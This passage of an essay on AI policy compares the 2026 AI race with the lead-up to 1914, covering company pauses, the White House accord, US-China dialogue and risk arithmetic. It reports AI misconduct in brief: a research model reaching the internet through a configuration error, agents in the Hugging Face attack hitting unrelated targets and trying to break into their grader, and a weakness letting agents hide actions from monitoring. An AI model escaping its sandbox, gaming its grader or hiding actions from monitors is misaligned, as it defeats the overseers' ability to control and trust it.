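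Amodei's September essay called for "pacing the frontier", also the name of an open letter he links to. The frontier means the most capable models. He asked companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever others did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He warned that some kinds of agreement between companies would be legally difficult without government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. A few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that acting on the agreement would be harder.

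Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, as KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

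On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. But companies joined it voluntarily, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The American and Chinese governments also began to cooperate on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a meeting in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent expected them to compare methods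 of testing advanced models before release. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency, quoted by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

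At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he thinks self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

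This record counts against the strongest version of the second claim, that competition makes restraint impossible. Schroeder argued that by 1914 the actions needed to avoid war had become unthinkable, but in 2026 the heads of competing companies publicly called for a slower pace, and two of those companies delayed their own work. The incidents also seem to have made restraint easier, whereas before 1914 each crisis had made the next retreat harder to accept.

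The record is much weaker evidence that restraint will last. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI systems reach critical levels of capability, but even a six-week delay by one company is less than an eighth of a year. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that it had to fix anyway. The promise to involve people in major military decisions requires little sacrifice, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would continue regardless. Disputes over chips and export controls also continued after the Shenzhen meeting, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

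Britain and Germany improved their relations between 1911 and 1913 but remained rivals. The most likely course for AI may be similar, with rivals cooperating in limited ways on dangers they both fear and still competing on nearly everything else. That would still be a race, but the cooperation could make it less dangerous.

### This disaster or some disaster

Hardly anyone says outright that the AI race must end in catastrophe. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close, but it is conditional, and they want governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligent AI.

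Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the 2025 collection that competition pushes companies and countries to neglect safety. He says this is already visible in commercial products, and expects the consequences to become more serious as AI makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals' AI systems can do, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but competitors have strong reasons to keep secrets. A fast, secret race would lead to both neglect of safety and uncertainty about what rivals' systems can do.

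Amodei thinks the choices of developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small, so he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for future ones.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much could depend on timing. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. They did little damage. But Amodei thinks a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet. If he is right, how much harm the same fault does depends on whether it appears before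 or after AI systems become that capable, and on whether anyone has repaired it by then, which would make such a disaster a confluence in Lebow's sense.

A very small change can also prevent a particular incident. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September because of a configuration error, and a correct setting would have closed that route. So a specific AI disaster could be as contingent as the murder of Franz Ferdinand, even if general progress in AI is almost impossible to stop.

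The chance of one particular disaster is different from the chance of some disaster, just as the chance of the war of August 1914 is different from the chance of some great war. If each of six developers independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent. Each disaster might depend on a trivial mistake, but with enough developers making mistakes, one of them would probably cause a disaster sooner or later. Having many developers makes progress hard to stop and also creates more ways for something to go wrong.

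Whether delay would help depends on how the risk changes over time. Lebow could argue that Europe needed to avoid war only until about 1917, when Germany's opportunity to fight one would end. AI has no obvious date after which the danger ends. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If it started at 5 per cent but fell by a fifth every year, the fifty-year chance would be about 22 per cent.

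A slower pace is therefore useful mainly if people use the time to reduce the risk. Amodei makes this point himself. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of more capable models from the weak ones they had, but he believes they can learn a great deal from today's models. His argument is reasonable, but it means that a pause without progress on safety would only postpone the danger.

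### Where the comparison with 1914 breaks down

Hindsight bias can affect comparisons between AI and 1914, even though it cannot directly distort a forecast about AI, whose outcome we do not yet know. If the First World War looks inevitable to us because it happened, anything that resembles the Europe of 1914 will look more dangerous than it should. We may also choose 1914 as a comparison because it ended so badly. Nye notes that the naval race between Britain and Germany was over by 1912, and it did not end in a war that year. Although it makes a less memorable story than the July crisis, that race may be just as good a precedent for AI.

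Another difference is that AI development is a continuing process, whereas a war begins when a government decides to fight. OpenAI stopped training in September and started again eleven days later. No government in August 1914 could have gone to war for eleven days and then returned to peace. Developers and governments get many chances to correct their course in AI, so it is harder to argue that it is already too late to do so. But Berchtold and Bethmann Hollweg could have avoided war that summer by making different decisions over a few weeks, while companies and governments would have to keep choosing a slower pace in AI for years.

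The two cases also differ in how much harm restraint would do. Few people would have suffered if Austria-Hungary had settled for a diplomatic success in July 1914. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, some people will die because of a delay. A good case for slowing down therefore has to show more than that disaster is possible. It has to show that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths.

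The improbable-war argument gives people who reject inevitability a reason to worry, since Afflerbach and Kießling both think that confidence in peace helped to bring about the war. Nye quotes *The Economist*'s judgement that complacency was the most troubling similarity between 1914 and the present.

The AI incidents of 2026 could encourage the same confidence, because the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and OpenAI's pauses ended quietly. Some dangers were less visible. In October, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the evaluators had not verified the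 repairs.
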